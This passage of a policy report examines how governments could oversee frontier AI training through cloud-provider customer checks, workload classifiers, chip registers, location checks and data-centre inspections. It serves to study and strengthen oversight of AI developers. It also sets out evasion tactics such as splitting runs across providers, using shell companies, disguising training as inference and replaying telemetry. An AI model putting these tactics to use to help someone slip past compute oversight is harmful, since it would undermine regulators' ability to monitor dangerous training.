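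The wider rule also means that some operators' compute figures aren't independent of the developer. Oracle can provide a figure that OpenAI didn't produce when OpenAI rents from it, but when Google DeepMind trains on Google's chips, the operator's and developer's figures both come from Google. The same is true of xAI at Colossus 2 and of Meta on its own chips, so in these cases a duty on the operator is in practice a duty on the developer or its parent company.

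## What can a cloud provider see, report and stop?

A cloud provider can see who pays for its chips, how many they rent and for how long, and it can cut off their access. It can probably tell when an ordinary customer is training a model, but a customer who disguises the work is harder to catch. Without reading the customer's code and data, it can't see what the model is for or how dangerous it might be. Premise 4, that providers can see and stop what matters, is therefore strongest for rules about the amount of compute. The premise also depends on the provider being independent of the developer, which it often isn't.

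### Four roles for a provider

Governments already make private companies enforce rules on their customers. Airlines have to check passengers' identities, keep records and refuse to board some people, and banks have similar duties. Heim and colleagues argue that cloud providers could do the same for AI in four roles: securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer.

A provider secures a model by guarding the machines that hold its weights. It keeps records of who its customers are and how much computing they use. It verifies what customers declare, such as their identity or the size of a training run. It enforces rules by denying or withdrawing a customer's access to computing.

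In 2024 Heim and colleagues judged some of these tasks much easier than others. Providers already keep most of the necessary records to bill customers, detect fraud and maintain their machines. Their security would probably stop opportunistic thieves but not hackers working for a state. They could verify identity, the type of work and the amount of compute, but not details such as which data a developer used. They can close an account at any time, but they can't block a particular model without looking at code or data.

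Heim and colleagues suggest that providers keep most information themselves and pass it to the government only when the law requires, for example when they suspect a violation. The government would then learn about suspicious customers without receiving records of every customer's work.

### From sign-up to a report

The most detailed plan for checking customers comes from Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, who adapt the KYC rules that banks follow. Suppose a company orders 20,000 H100s for 60 days, and the threshold is 10^25 FLOP. Their scheme would work roughly like this:

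1. The provider works out how much compute the order would supply and sees that it could exceed the threshold. At specialist clouds' prices the order would cost about $58 million to $100 million, so the company will have negotiated it with sales staff.
2. The company provides its name, proof of incorporation, address and tax number, and a list of its directors and senior managers. It also names its beneficial owners, meaning the people who control it or own at least a quarter of it.
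3. The provider checks these details against government registers, sanctions lists and export-control lists.
4. The company explains in general terms what it wants the chips for. If it plans to rent some of them out again, the provider investigates who will use them.
5. Once work begins, the provider adds up the chip-hours and watches for use that doesn't fit the stated purpose.
6. If the company matches a profile that the government has defined as high-risk, the provider reports it. Warning signs could include unclear funding, strong ties to a country of concern, or a request for far more compute than leading models typically need.
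7. The provider keeps a record of whom it served and whom it refused, in case investigators need it later.

For customers who do not say in advance how much compute they need, Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold. A customer running 20,000 chips at 40 per cent of peak speed would trigger these after about 7 and 12 days and reach the threshold after 14. The provider would have about a week from the first warning to finish its checks. If it had not finished by then, it would end the customer's access.

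Under this scheme, a well-known American developer with clear funding could pass every check and train a model above the threshold, and the provider would have nothing to report unless the order was unusually large. Heim and colleagues later proposed closing this gap by having providers check the reports that developers make to the government.

KYC is expensive in banking. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022. They expect cloud providers to spend far less because few of their customers use enough compute to require checks. This is plausible for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but a threshold of 10^23 FLOP would also cover many universities and small companies.

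### What the bill shows

A provider can learn a lot about a customer's work without opening the customer's files. The table is based on the assessment by Heim and colleagues. Bare metal, where the customer installs all the software, has its own column because the provider loses one source of information.

| Information | What it shows | Available on bare metal? | How a customer could hide it |
|---|---|---|---|
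| Name, payment details, internet addresses | Who the customer claims to be | Yes | False documents or shell companies |
| Type and number of chips, hours of use | The most compute the customer could have used | Yes | Almost impossible with a single provider |
| Power draw and traffic between machines | Whether many chips are working together, and how hard | Yes | Change how the program runs, and lose speed |
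| Readings from inside the machines, such as how busy the chips are | How much of the capacity the customer uses, and probably for what | Hard to collect | Change how the program runs, and lose speed |
| Code and data | What the model is and what it learned from | No | Providers don't normally look |

The second row is the most useful for a compute threshold. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, give the standard formula:

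compute = peak speed × utilisation × seconds × number of chips

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. For the company with 20,000 chips, the calculation is

10^15 × 0.4 × (60 × 86,400) × 20,000 ≈ 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP

which is about four times the threshold. If the provider can't measure utilisation, it can assume a typical figure or estimate one from power use. At 30 per cent the total would be 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and at 50 per cent it would be 5.2 × 10^25. The error makes no difference to this customer, but it could put one nearer the threshold on the wrong side.

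Avellar and Grunewald would use the formula to audit cloud providers. They have in mind a rule that lets foreign cloud companies buy American chips only if they limit the compute they supply to certain customers. Twice a year, each provider would calculate every large customer's total, check it against the hours billed, and report to the US export-control agency or an approved auditor. They rate the audits' effectiveness as medium, based on their own judgement rather than a test. A 60-day run could start and finish between two reports, so the audits might reveal a violation but would often come too late to stop it.

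A customer's total compute is also only an upper limit on the size of any one training run. Egan and Heim estimate that developing a model can take two to four times as much compute as the final training run, because of the experiments along the way. If the company split its 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP in that proportion, its final run used between 1 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is much closer to the threshold.

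A provider can learn almost nothing about its very largest customers' individual runs from their total compute use. With a million H100-equivalents at Abilene, OpenAI could do 10^26 FLOP every three days. Oracle's bill would be the same whether OpenAI spent a month on one huge run, on hundreds of experiments or on answering users. A developer could therefore understate the size of a run and describe the rest of its compute as inference, and the provider would have no reason to doubt this based on the bill.

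### Telling training from other work

To catch such a developer, a provider has to work out what the chips were doing. Large training runs have some recognisable features, such as thousands of chips passing results to one another in a regular pattern and working at a fairly constant rate, with little traffic to or from the internet. In interviews with Heim and colleagues in 2023 and early 2024, six commercial providers said that companies like them often collect this kind of data to improve their services.

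Power use can also help a provider tell training from inference, because the chips in a training run work in step and their peaks in power coincide. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites an earlier study of cloud data centres in which training left about 3 per cent of the power capacity spare and inference left about 21 per cent.

However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that power use alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Readings from a single meter for a whole building are even harder to interpret. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models them as the combined power use of one dominant training run and many smaller ones, which can rise and fall at a similar rhythm to the dominant run. Cloud providers have an advantage because they can measure each machine separately and know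 which customer is using it.

A cloud provider can't reliably tell training from inference by the precision of the numbers used. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that developers have trained large language models with low-precision numbers too.

Software can combine several clues to classify a customer's work. Heim and colleagues describe early classifiers that distinguished AI workloads across ten model designs with 95 per cent accuracy. But the researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, on few kinds of machine, so real customers' work would probably be harder to classify. Heim and colleagues also thought a 5 per cent error rate might be too high if a mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

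In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* noted that nobody had systematically tested classifiers against customers who try to fool them. Two months later, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) published such a test in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They recorded nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use, every second during 1,404 runs on nine kinds of chip. Their classifier separated training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy. It caught 98.9 per cent of training and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of everything else.

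Even this false-alarm rate could be a problem if few jobs involve training. If a provider checked 1,000 jobs and 20 of them were training, it would flag about 20 correctly and 30 incorrectly. It could reduce false alarms by checking only customers with enough chips to reach the threshold, and by asking flagged customers for an explanation before reporting them.

Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds inventing ways to disguise training and improving the classifier to catch them. They tested the classifier on each kind of disguise after training it only on the others. Its average accuracy was 92.2 per cent, even though they had designed some of the disguises by studying earlier versions of it. Accuracy was below 90 per cent on five of the 20 kinds, and only 43 per cent on the hardest.

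The study's largest experiments used eight chips in one machine. Training on thousands of chips may be easier to recognise because the traffic between machines provides another clue, but the study did not test this.

### Splitting a run among providers

The company with 20,000 chips could also try to avoid the threshold by using several providers. If it rented 4,000 chips from each of five providers for 60 days, each provider would supply about 8 × 10^24 FLOP, below 10^25, but the total would be 4.1 × 10^25. Egan and Heim call this "structuring", a term from banking.

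Training in five places at once requires the sites to exchange a lot of data, which the next section covers. The company could avoid this by renting all 20,000 chips from one provider for 12 days, then moving the partly trained model to the next. Each provider would again supply about 8 × 10^24 FLOP. But the company would need to find five providers that each had 20,000 chips free at the right time.

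Heim and colleagues recommend that providers look at the rate of computing as well as the total. A customer with 20,000 chips could reach 10^25 FLOP in 14 days, so a provider could start its checks on the first day even if the contract ended after 12 days. A customer with 4,000 chips would need 72 days. A rule covering anyone who could reach the threshold within 90 days would therefore catch both kinds of split.

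The early warnings in Egan and Heim's scheme would also help. Each provider in the example supplies 83 per cent of the threshold, so all five would receive the 80 per cent warning. The company would need nine providers to stay below the 50 per cent warning.

Splitting a training run among providers gets harder as the run gets larger relative to the threshold. A run the size of Grok 4's, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, would need more than 50 providers to keep each one below 10^25, but only six to keep each one below 10^26. Heim and colleagues argued in 2024 that few companies could supply enough compute for such a split. Anthropic already rents from at least five providers for ordinary business reasons, so using six would not necessarily look suspicious.

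#### Sharing records

The obvious remedy is to add up all the providers' records. Avellar and Grunewald propose a platform through which cloud companies would share information, much as banks do to detect fraud. If the company in the example used its own name with every provider, the platform would reveal the split immediately.

A customer might instead set up five shell companies. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which considers much more determined evaders, recommends assuming that many apparently separate cloud customers could be one coordinated actor. Providers would then have to compare beneficial owners as well as company names, and the quality of their identity checks would limit how well the platform worked.

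Sharing also creates legal and commercial risks because cloud providers are competitors. A list of who buys how much from whom could help them fix prices or win each other's customers. Egan and Heim warn that American antitrust law may restrict such sharing, but they take some hope from a statement by the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission that companies could properly share information about cybersecurity threats. They also suggest private set intersection, which lets two companies find the names on both their lists without revealing the rest.

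Alternatively, each provider could report to the government, and officials could add up the figures. Providers would then learn nothing about each other's customers, but the government would hold a detailed record of AI companies' computing, which hackers would want to steal. Neither arrangement would include providers in countries that refused to take part.

### When the customer controls the machine

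Some universities choose the cloud for its autonomy, but that autonomy can also weaken oversight. Customers have the most control on bare metal, where the provider can still calculate an upper limit on compute but loses most of the measurements it would use to classify the work.

Rahman and Tajdari's good results for cloud customers depend on the provider controlling the machine's operating system. On bare metal, the customer controls it and could send false readings. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tested a method that doesn't rely on the machine's software. They clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 930 five-second samples of its current. From these samples, a classifier could distinguish between training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy.

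Gargiulo and Kulp also tested four ways of disguising training as inference. For three of them, their classifier caught at least 99 per cent of the training after learning from the other disguises. The fourth mixes inference with brief updates to a small set of extra parameters. The classifier caught 48 to 88 per cent of this training, and at least 98 per cent once they added a rule to detect the dip in power during each update.

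A cloud provider owns its machines, so it could fit probes like these even to those it rents out as bare metal. It would need a lot of them, though, and a method that works on one chip may not work as well across a data centre. All the models in the test had 21 billion parameters or fewer.

Disguising a run is also expensive. The four methods reduced training speed by between 28 and 69 per cent. If the same held for the company with 20,000 chips, it would have to rent them for at least 39 per cent longer, at an extra cost of $22 million or more. The run would also finish at least three weeks later, which would matter to a developer in a close race. Some developers might still accept the expense and delay to hide a forbidden run, but few would do so just to avoid filing a report.

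### Confidential data and the US Constitution

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer "confidential computing", which keeps data encrypted or isolated even while a chip is working on it. The provider then can't read the customer's code or data, even if a government orders it to, but it can still see how many chips the customer uses and for how long.

American law may draw a similar line between usage figures and content. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, but the US Supreme Court has held that people generally lose this protection for information they voluntarily give to a company, such as the phone numbers they dial. Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, thinks this rule would probably cover billing records and compute totals but probably not encrypted files, because the customer has taken deliberate steps to keep those private. No court has settled the question for data in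 the cloud.

Lu argues that if a law made cloud providers inspect training data, courts might treat them as agents of the government, and the Fourth Amendment would then limit what they could do. Several courts have treated internet companies that choose to look for images of child sexual abuse as private parties, to whom the Amendment doesn't apply, because American law requires companies to report such images when they find them but not to look for them.

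Lu also sees problems under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to force people to speak. Courts usually let the government require businesses to disclose factual, uncontroversial information. The date and size of a training run would probably qualify, but a provider's opinion on whether a model could help criminals might not. Lu thinks that forcing a provider to write software to break its own encryption would likely be unconstitutional.

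These are one legal scholar's arguments, and courts could disagree. If Lu is right, the safest rule would require providers to report only numbers they already have. That would work for a threshold based only on FLOP, but not for the lower threshold that Executive Order 14110 set for models trained mainly on biological data, because the provider would have to know what the data was.

Confidential computing might eventually help with this. Heim and colleagues describe how a customer could use it to prove one fact about its work, such as whether it used a particular dataset, without revealing anything else. As of 2024, nobody had fully tested this approach under commercial conditions.

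European privacy law mostly protects individuals, so it places fewer limits on sharing data about companies. But Heim and colleagues expect disputes if the US makes its providers report on European customers, since the EU's highest court has struck down two agreements on sending personal data from the EU to the US.

### Resellers and small providers

When a company rents chips and sublets them, the owner knows how many chips it has supplied but may know only the reseller's name. The reseller knows the user but may have little access to the machines. Egan and Heim would require the owner to investigate anyone its customer sublets to. This could work for one reseller with a few large users, but in a longer chain each company relies on the next to be honest.

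A government might reasonably exempt small providers, since one with 2,000 H100s would need almost five months to supply 10^25 FLOP. But a customer could then rent from ten providers of that size and have 20,000 chips without any checks. For small providers, a lighter duty might be enough, such as reporting the name and chip-hours of any customer who rents more than a few hundred chips.

Making small providers follow the full scheme could drive some out of business. Heim and colleagues worry that regulation would strengthen the hyperscalers, which can more easily afford lawyers and monitoring software. They suggest that public agencies such as the US standards institute, NIST, help develop shared tools and standards.

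### Refusing service and cutting customers off

Egan and Heim point out that a provider, unlike a chip seller, can stop supplying compute at any time. It can also limit the number of chips or slow the work while it investigates. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers refuse to supply enough compute for a run above the threshold until the developer proves it has notified the government.

A cloud provider can stop a training run more effectively by refusing it at the start than by cutting it off halfway. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so a developer that loses access after 30 days can take its latest copy to another provider and continue, if it can find enough chips. The half-trained model may also be useful already.

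Closing an account can also harm people who have nothing to do with the training run. If OpenAI used the same provider to train a model and to serve its users, closing its whole account would interrupt service for those users. The provider could withdraw only the machines doing the training, but it would first have to identify them, so it needs accurate classification to stop a run as well as to detect one.

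### Providers with a stake in the result

A provider may have strong reasons not to use these powers. If Google, Amazon or Microsoft reported a violation by Anthropic, it could lose a very large customer and reduce the value of its stake in the company.

The same three companies also compete with Anthropic, which gives them a reason to be too strict. A provider could use its checks to delay a rival's training run or to learn when the rival's next model is coming. A fixed duty to report a number would give providers less opportunity to do this than a duty to judge whether a customer is dangerous.

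Heim and colleagues propose guarding against collusion between close partners with extra outside scrutiny, a whistleblower scheme and perhaps limits on the partnerships. Experience with banks suggests that penalties matter too. Egan and Heim say American banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, while regulators did little to enforce them. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000.

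The conflict is greatest when a company trains models on its own chips. It has no outside customer to identify, and refusing service would mean stopping its own project. Technical checks are also weaker because the company controls both the machines and the software that monitors them. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that it could invent readings, or replay those from a permitted job while running a forbidden one. Rahman and Tajdari's method would work here only if the chips had hardware that prevented such tampering.

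Heim and colleagues suggest that regulators may have to inspect these companies directly. A regulator could install its own power probes, but Gargiulo and Kulp expect this to require physical access and probably a continuous presence on site. When a developer rents compute, the government could leave checking to a provider such as Oracle or Amazon. It would have to do much of that checking itself to oversee Google's training of Gemini or xAI's work at Colossus 2.

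## What do rules on chips and data centres reach that rules on cloud providers miss?

Unlike rules on cloud providers, rules on chips and data centres can cover developers that own their machines. They also let a government count machines without relying on the developer or its cloud provider. But with today's technology, they give a government little information about who is using a chip or why, and few ways to stop a training run that has already begun. Premise 5, that such rules work less well than rules on cloud providers, is therefore right about monitoring use and stopping training runs but wrong about coverage.

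### Few factories, many resellers

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, estimates that fewer than 20 factories can make advanced AI chips. TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and two or three companies dominate the fast memory that AI chips need, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The latter paper describes monitoring production as feasible, partly because inspectors can easily tell AI chips from the phone chips that some of the same factories make.

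In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the computer scientist Samar Ansari warns that hardware controls will lose their force if chip production spreads to more countries. China is trying to build its own supply, but it is still far behind, at least in quantity. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory.

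Chips become much harder to follow after they leave the factory. According to Avellar and Grunewald, many pass from Nvidia to server builders such as Dell and Super Micro, then to a few large distributors, and finally to small resellers worldwide. Following every chip through these sales would be impractical. A government can refuse a licence before a sale, but once a reseller has the chips, the government depends mostly on paperwork and investigation.

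American law doesn't hold Nvidia or a server builder responsible for what a reseller does later, unless the company knew that the reseller meant to divert the chips. A company that sees warning signs has a duty to ask questions, so it can't avoid responsibility by choosing not to find out. Foreign resellers are liable too, but punishing one may require arresting someone abroad and extraditing them.

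Investigators therefore tend to discover diversions late. *5G CATS* (2026) describes a Californian server dealer arrested in October 2026, whom prosecutors accuse of sending more than $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore using false paperwork. In this and similar cases, investigators worked out what had happened from shipping and payment records, months or years afterwards.

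The largest disputed case involves Megaspeed, a cloud provider based in Singapore. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, according to press reports quoted by Epoch AI, but Nvidia had counted servers equivalent to about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. In December 2026, Nvidia's Jensen Huang told Congress that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips. According to a congressman's account reported in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026), Huang conceded under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China.

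Whatever happened to the other 50,000 chips, the case shows a weakness in relying on cloud providers. A rule requiring Megaspeed to check its customers would have relied on the company under suspicion to do the checking. A count of Megaspeed's chips by an outsider would have depended less on the company's honesty.

### How many chips have smugglers moved?

The best estimate, from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected.

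Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. In the first, it added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say smugglers diverted, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, nearly nine-tenths of them from the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases. It reduced this figure because some allegations may be false and some diverted chips may never have reached China. It then scaled the result up, assuming that investigators and journalists had detected about a quarter of the diversions, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent. This gave a median of 530,000.

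The other method starts from the Chinese black market. Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers by the chips each might sell in a year, then added an allowance for smuggling that bypasses these sellers, to get about 700,000. The two figures are close, but they aren't fully independent, because both draw on some of the same press reports and probably count some of the same chips. The detection rate is also little more than an informed guess, based partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud.

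Earlier estimates were lower but overlap with this one. CNAS (2025), a think tank in Washington, found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. In listings for complete servers, sellers claimed an average stock of around 1,200 chips per listing. Epoch AI converts CNAS's central estimate for 2024 to 103,000 H100-equivalents, compared with its own estimate of 159,000 for that year. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated the total to the end of 2025 at 452,000.

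Customs records provide a partial check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy roughly 180,000 H100-equivalents. This covers only one route, so it is consistent with a total of several hundred thousand but doesn't rule out a much higher or lower one.

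By Epoch AI's median estimate, smuggled chips made up about 3 per cent of the world's AI compute but roughly a third of China's. Ansari cites an expert's view that diversion is "relatively small and insignificant", which is a reasonable description of the global share but not of the Chinese one.

The number of chips in a training run is a more useful comparison for a training threshold. At 40 per cent of peak speed, a developer needs about 32,000 H100-equivalents to reach 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. The median estimate is enough chips for about 20 clusters of that size, and the low estimate is enough for nine. A run the size of Grok 4's would need about 160,000 chips over the same 90 days. A control on chip sales can therefore cover 97 per cent of the world's compute and still miss enough chips for a very large run.

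However, the smuggled chips are not all in one place. Sellers told reporters about orders of 200 to 300 chips, and one described an order of 2,000. A buyer would need 16 orders of that size to reach 32,000 chips, but only two to get the 3,200 chips needed to reach 10^25 FLOP in 90 days.

Chinese developers can also use American chips without smuggling them. Fortune (2025) relayed a report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to train models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home. Epoch AI's estimate leaves out compute that Chinese customers use abroad, which American rules generally allow. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, lists remote access separately from smuggling. A provider that checked its customers could catch this use,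 whereas a chip seller might see only a legal sale to a company in Malaysia.

### Finding a chip after the sale

#### Location checks

A chip's response time can show roughly where it is. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back, and the server measures the round-trip time. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. If the server were in Singapore, that would rule out mainland China.

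A slow reply proves much less, because the chip could be far away or have a poor connection. An owner who wants to hide a chip's location can also delay its replies. A regulator would therefore have to ask owners to prove where their chips are, and investigate any who can't.

Making a chip seem closer to a trusted server than it is would be harder. Avellar and Grunewald warn that smugglers could use very fast private connections to fool a system that assumes ordinary internet speeds, or take control of one of the trusted servers. Scher and Thiergart consider theft of the chip's secret key the main risk, since a machine near the server could then answer for the chip.

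Cost is not much of an obstacle. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost less than $1 million to develop and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run. Ansari estimates that the whole system would cost under $1 million over several years. Even the higher estimate is tiny compared with Nvidia's sales.

Researchers have built a basic version of chip tracking for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own. The American chip industry's trade association nevertheless called the tracking requirements in a bill before Congress "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports a congressman's claim that Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could track the chips. There is no written record of this, but Nvidia's development work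 also suggests that tracking is feasible.

Location checks have two large gaps. They work only when a chip is running and connected, so they can't detect a theft during shipping until the chip fails to report from its destination. They also show where a chip is but not who is using it, so a chip in Malaysia would pass the check even if Chinese engineers were training a model on it.

#### Asking for chips back

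Avellar and Grunewald also suggest a method that needs no new technology in the chip. A government would keep a register of serial numbers and owners, choose some chips at random, and give their owners 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby American embassy or trade office. An owner who had secretly moved the chips to another country would struggle to get them back in time.

This works well when many chips are missing. If a fraction *m* of an owner's chips is gone and inspectors ask for *n* of them, the chance of choosing at least one missing chip is

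1 − (1 − *m*)^*n*

If an owner had lost 50,000 of 136,000 chips (37 per cent), ten random requests would have a 99 per cent chance of exposing the loss. If only 1 per cent were missing, inspectors would need about 300 requests for a 95 per cent chance. The burden on owners would be small, since one study of Nvidia chips found that technicians already replace about nine in every 2,000 each year. But embassy staff would have to store valuable chips and learn to recognise fakes.

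#### Inspections

An inspector can also visit a data centre, compare a sample of serial numbers with the register, and photograph what is there. Avellar and Grunewald propose that the owner first supply the export licence, an inventory, a plan of the racks and the shipping records. The final report would list the verified chips and explain any missing ones.

Inspectors can be fooled. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants sent the real servers to China, then filled a site with dummies carrying copied labels and serial numbers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the credentials of the company's representatives and confirm that the machines work. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the bill mentions only "periodic" audits, which might give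 an owner time to move equipment around.

Visits take a lot of staff, and the US export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, has a small budget and outdated technology. Avellar and Grunewald would therefore have approved private auditors do much of the work, but no system for approving them exists yet.

### What is ready, and what will take years

Sales controls, inspections and location checks don't measure how much work a chip has done. To find that out without asking the operator, a regulator would need a meter in the chip itself. Nvidia's H100 chips already have counters that record their operations, but engineers designed them for finding faults, and whoever controls the chip's low-level software can access them.

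One proposed design would add thousands of security circuits to each chip. Each circuit would hold an allowance that fell as the chip worked, and when it ran out, the circuit would disable part of the chip until the owner obtained a new digital licence. Each circuit needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would use about 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an H100. Another design puts a separate monitoring processor beside the AI chip, in a case that wipes its secret keys if someone opens it.

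The table combines Ansari's feasibility ratings for 20 mechanisms with those of Avellar and Grunewald, who looked for methods a government could introduce in about a year. Both sets of ratings are based on earlier research and judgement, not on new tests.

| Mechanism | What it would add | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Export licences | Refusal of a sale before delivery | In use |
| Comparing countries' trade records | Signs of large-scale smuggling | Usable now |
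| On-site inspection | Which chips are at a site that day | Usable now, but needs many staff |
| Register of chips | Who should have each chip, and where | Needs engineering and administrative work |
| Random return requests | Whether chips are still in the country | About a year, but untried for chips |
| Location checks by software | Rough location of a working chip | About a year |
| Tamper-resistant meters | How much work a chip has done | Years of development |
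| Expiring licences and off-switches | Power to stop a chip after its sale | Years of development |
| Approval of each large run by several governments | Shared power to prevent a run | No prototype |

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop mechanisms such as meters, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. If work began now, enough chips would have them some time between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

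New chips could spread faster than this. If chip sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, chips sold in the latest two years will make up about 84 per cent of all AI compute. But an evader needs only 32,000 H100-equivalents to complete a 10^26 FLOP run in 90 days, and suppliers had sold about 20 million without these meters by the end of 2025. Older chips would remain a loophole until they wore out or became too slow to be useful.

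A determined owner could also attack the meter. Ansari thinks a wealthy state could physically alter individual chips but not thousands of them, so the protection would not have to be perfect. A hidden flaw introduced during design or manufacture would be more dangerous, since every chip in the series would have it.

Political objections may be harder to overcome. An off-switch under American control would let the US disable another country's AI industry, so countries that import chips have good reason to refuse it. Giving several governments joint control would make the switch less threatening, but nobody has designed such a system in detail.

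### What outsiders can learn about a large data centre

Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, xAI's site in Memphis, is the world's largest AI data centre. It should therefore have at least as much computing power as Abilene, which has about a million H100-equivalents. At the ratio of chips to power in OpenAI's 2025 data centres, that many would draw about 1.1 gigawatts. Newer chips need less power for the same work, so Colossus 2 may draw less, but its draw is still comparable to the output of a nuclear reactor.

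A site of this size is practically impossible to hide because of the land, permits and power it needs. Almost all the electricity ends up as heat, so the site needs a huge cooling plant. Satellite images can show the buildings and cooling equipment, and infrared cameras can detect the heat. Size also makes it possible to compare sites in different countries. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, in northern China, has only 7 per cent of Colossus 2's computing capacity.

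A government register of data centres could add details outsiders can't see, such as the number and type of chips, their serial numbers, and the names of the owner and operator. American export rules already require some approved foreign data centres to keep inventories and report twice a year. A register entry would also let regulators estimate the most training a site could have done, even if its owner refused to describe its work.

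For a site as large as Colossus 2, that limit is too high to be useful. At 40 per cent of peak speed, a million H100-equivalents can do about 3 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, and the buildings, power lines and cooling plant would look the same whatever the chips were computing. Oracle's bill for Abilene likewise gives little information about OpenAI's individual runs there.

A site's appearance doesn't reveal its users either. In 2026 xAI began renting part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic. If a register had listed xAI as the only user, the entry would have become wrong without any visible change to the site. To correct it, a regulator would need a report from xAI or Anthropic.

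#### How small must a site be to go unnoticed?

Scher and Thiergart estimate that a site with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, as much electricity as 5,500 American homes use. At that rate, a cluster that could perform 10^26 FLOP in 90 days would need about 38 megawatts, and one that could perform 10^25 FLOP in the same time would need less than 4.

A register of sites above 30 megawatts could therefore include every single-site cluster of H100s able to reach the higher threshold in that time. A register for the lower threshold would have to include much smaller sites. About 500 data centres were already above 10 megawatts in 2023. More than 80 per cent of data centres' power use then was unrelated to AI, so inspectors would spend a lot of time on irrelevant buildings.

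The power limit would also need regular updating. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the work chips do per watt grows by a factor of 1.6 each year. If that continues, a cluster as powerful as one that needs 38 megawatts today could run on less than 10 in three years.

### Training across many sites

A developer can train one model at several data centres. In one common method, each site trains its own copy of the model on different data, and the sites regularly exchange and combine their updates so the copies don't diverge. Ordinary methods do this after every training step, which requires very fast connections. Newer methods let each site train for longer between exchanges, so slower connections are enough.

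Scher and Thiergart give the example of 20 sites with 5,000 H100s each. Together, the sites could reach 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days if they worked as efficiently as a single site. Each would draw 6 megawatts, so a register of sites above 10 megawatts would miss them all.

The largest multi-site runs have used connections that few organisations could match. Google trained the largest version of its first Gemini model across several data centres, using its own private network, but has not said how many sites it used. Scher and Thiergart cite outside estimates of 12 to 19 groups of 4,096 TPUs, or about 49,000 to 78,000 in total. Gemini shows that a very large run can be spread over several sites, but not that it could be spread over many small ones without anyone noticing.

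Runs over ordinary internet connections have been much smaller. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents. Training a model of that size on a trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the EU's threshold. One of these projects, INTELLECT-1, exchanged results only every 38 minutes, which would make the traffic harder to recognise. It is still unclear whether such methods can work for the largest models.

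Scher and Thiergart suggest, as an illustration, that splitting a training run over 20 sites might raise its cost by 30 per cent. If each chip rents for $2 to $3.50 an hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP would then cost an extra $40 million to $70 million, which a government breaking a treaty might well pay.

#### Why track chips instead of sites?

Scher and Thiergart expect tracking chips to be more reliable than looking for secret data centres, partly because a state could hide small sites and link them together. They also note that most data centres do no AI work, and that some are military sites that governments won't open to inspectors. But the chips come from a handful of factories, where inspectors could start counting them.

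Scher and Thiergart's argument is convincing for new chips, but governments would also have to find the chips they have already lost track of. The high end of Epoch AI's estimate of chip smuggling is more than five times the low end, so chip tracking is not reliable yet. A state that bought or smuggled chips before tracking began could put them in the kind of small sites that Scher and Thiergart worry about.

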